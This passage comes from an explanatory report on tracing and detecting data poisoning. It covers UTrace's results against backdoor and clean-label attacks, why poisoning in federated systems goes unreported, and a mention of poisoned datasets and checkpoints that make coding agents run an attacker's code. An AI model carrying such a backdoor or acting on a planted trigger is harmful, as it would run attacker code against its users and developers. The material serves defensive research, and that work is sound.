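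An earlier system, Camel, instead removes each owner's influence from the model in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This can fail when two owners hold the same poisoned data, because removing one owner's influence leaves the other's in place. UTrace's scores do not depend on the number of copies.

Rose and colleagues tested ten owners with similar mixtures of data and spread the same amount of poison over one to four of them. They set the threshold for accusing an owner so that about 0.1% of honest owners would exceed it when the model made an ordinary mistake. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace identified.

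| Attack | Labels | Data | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Label flipping | Wrong | Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% | 44.7% |
| Mislabelling a group of similar images | Wrong | CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew, aimed at one image | Correct | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor | Correct | CIFAR-10 | 35.3% | 0.2% |
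| Trigger in randomly chosen features | Wrong | Malware | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| Trigger in features important to the model | Correct | Malware | 100% | 98.4% |

On images, clean-label attacks were much harder to trace, but they also poisoned less of the training data (1%, compared with 5% for BadNets). Both malware attacks poisoned 1%, and the clean-label one was far easier to trace, so correct labels alone do not make an attack hard to trace. The choice of features probably explains the malware result, since a trigger in important features has a stronger effect on the gradients.

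Ranking owners by score can still help when no owner exceeds the threshold. For Witches' Brew, the highest-scoring owner was malicious every time, although the percentages suggest there were only 24 attacks.

Data owners do not have to keep their data or take part in the investigation, but the training system must save its records in advance. For CIFAR-10, UTrace compressed each last-layer gradient to 64 numbers and saved it at 50 points, for a total of 160 million numbers across 50,000 images. With protection against servers that cheat, one trace took about three and a half minutes on a local network and just over six hours on a simulated long-distance network. Preparing the records took 1,372 hours.

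Someone must also notice and honestly report a wrong prediction, and malicious owners must be in the minority. In federated averaging, the server has no gradients for individual examples, so it would have to ask the clients for them, and a malicious client could send fake ones.

### Reported incidents

Chen and colleagues' study is a simulation, despite its title, and so is the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Neither reports a confirmed case of poisoning in a deployed federated system.

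A lack of reports would be weak evidence that no attack has happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 82% accuracy may not know that it could have reached 85%. A backdoor may show no sign until someone uses the trigger. Even an operator who suspects poisoning may be unable to confirm it, because the data is on the clients' devices and secure aggregation may have hidden the updates. The company may also prefer not to publish what it finds. If only one attack in 20 became public, a lack of reports would be 95% as likely after one attack as after none.

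Many operators may also lack the tools to detect an attack. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, of which only three (IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower) include a defence against poisoning. Five of the nine industrial platforms are listed without secure aggregation, so their operators could add a detector that inspects individual updates. The list covers what the software supports, which may differ from what each deployment uses.

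Attacks through public datasets and shared models are a separate problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints, the saved parameters that developers share, can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The victim downloads the poisoned file directly, so no updates from honest clients dilute its effect, and investigators can examine the file afterwards. These cases show that poisoned training material can cause serious harm, but not how often the poisoning would survive federated averaging. An honest client could also bring this kind of attack into federated training by downloading a poisoned dataset and using it to train a federated model.
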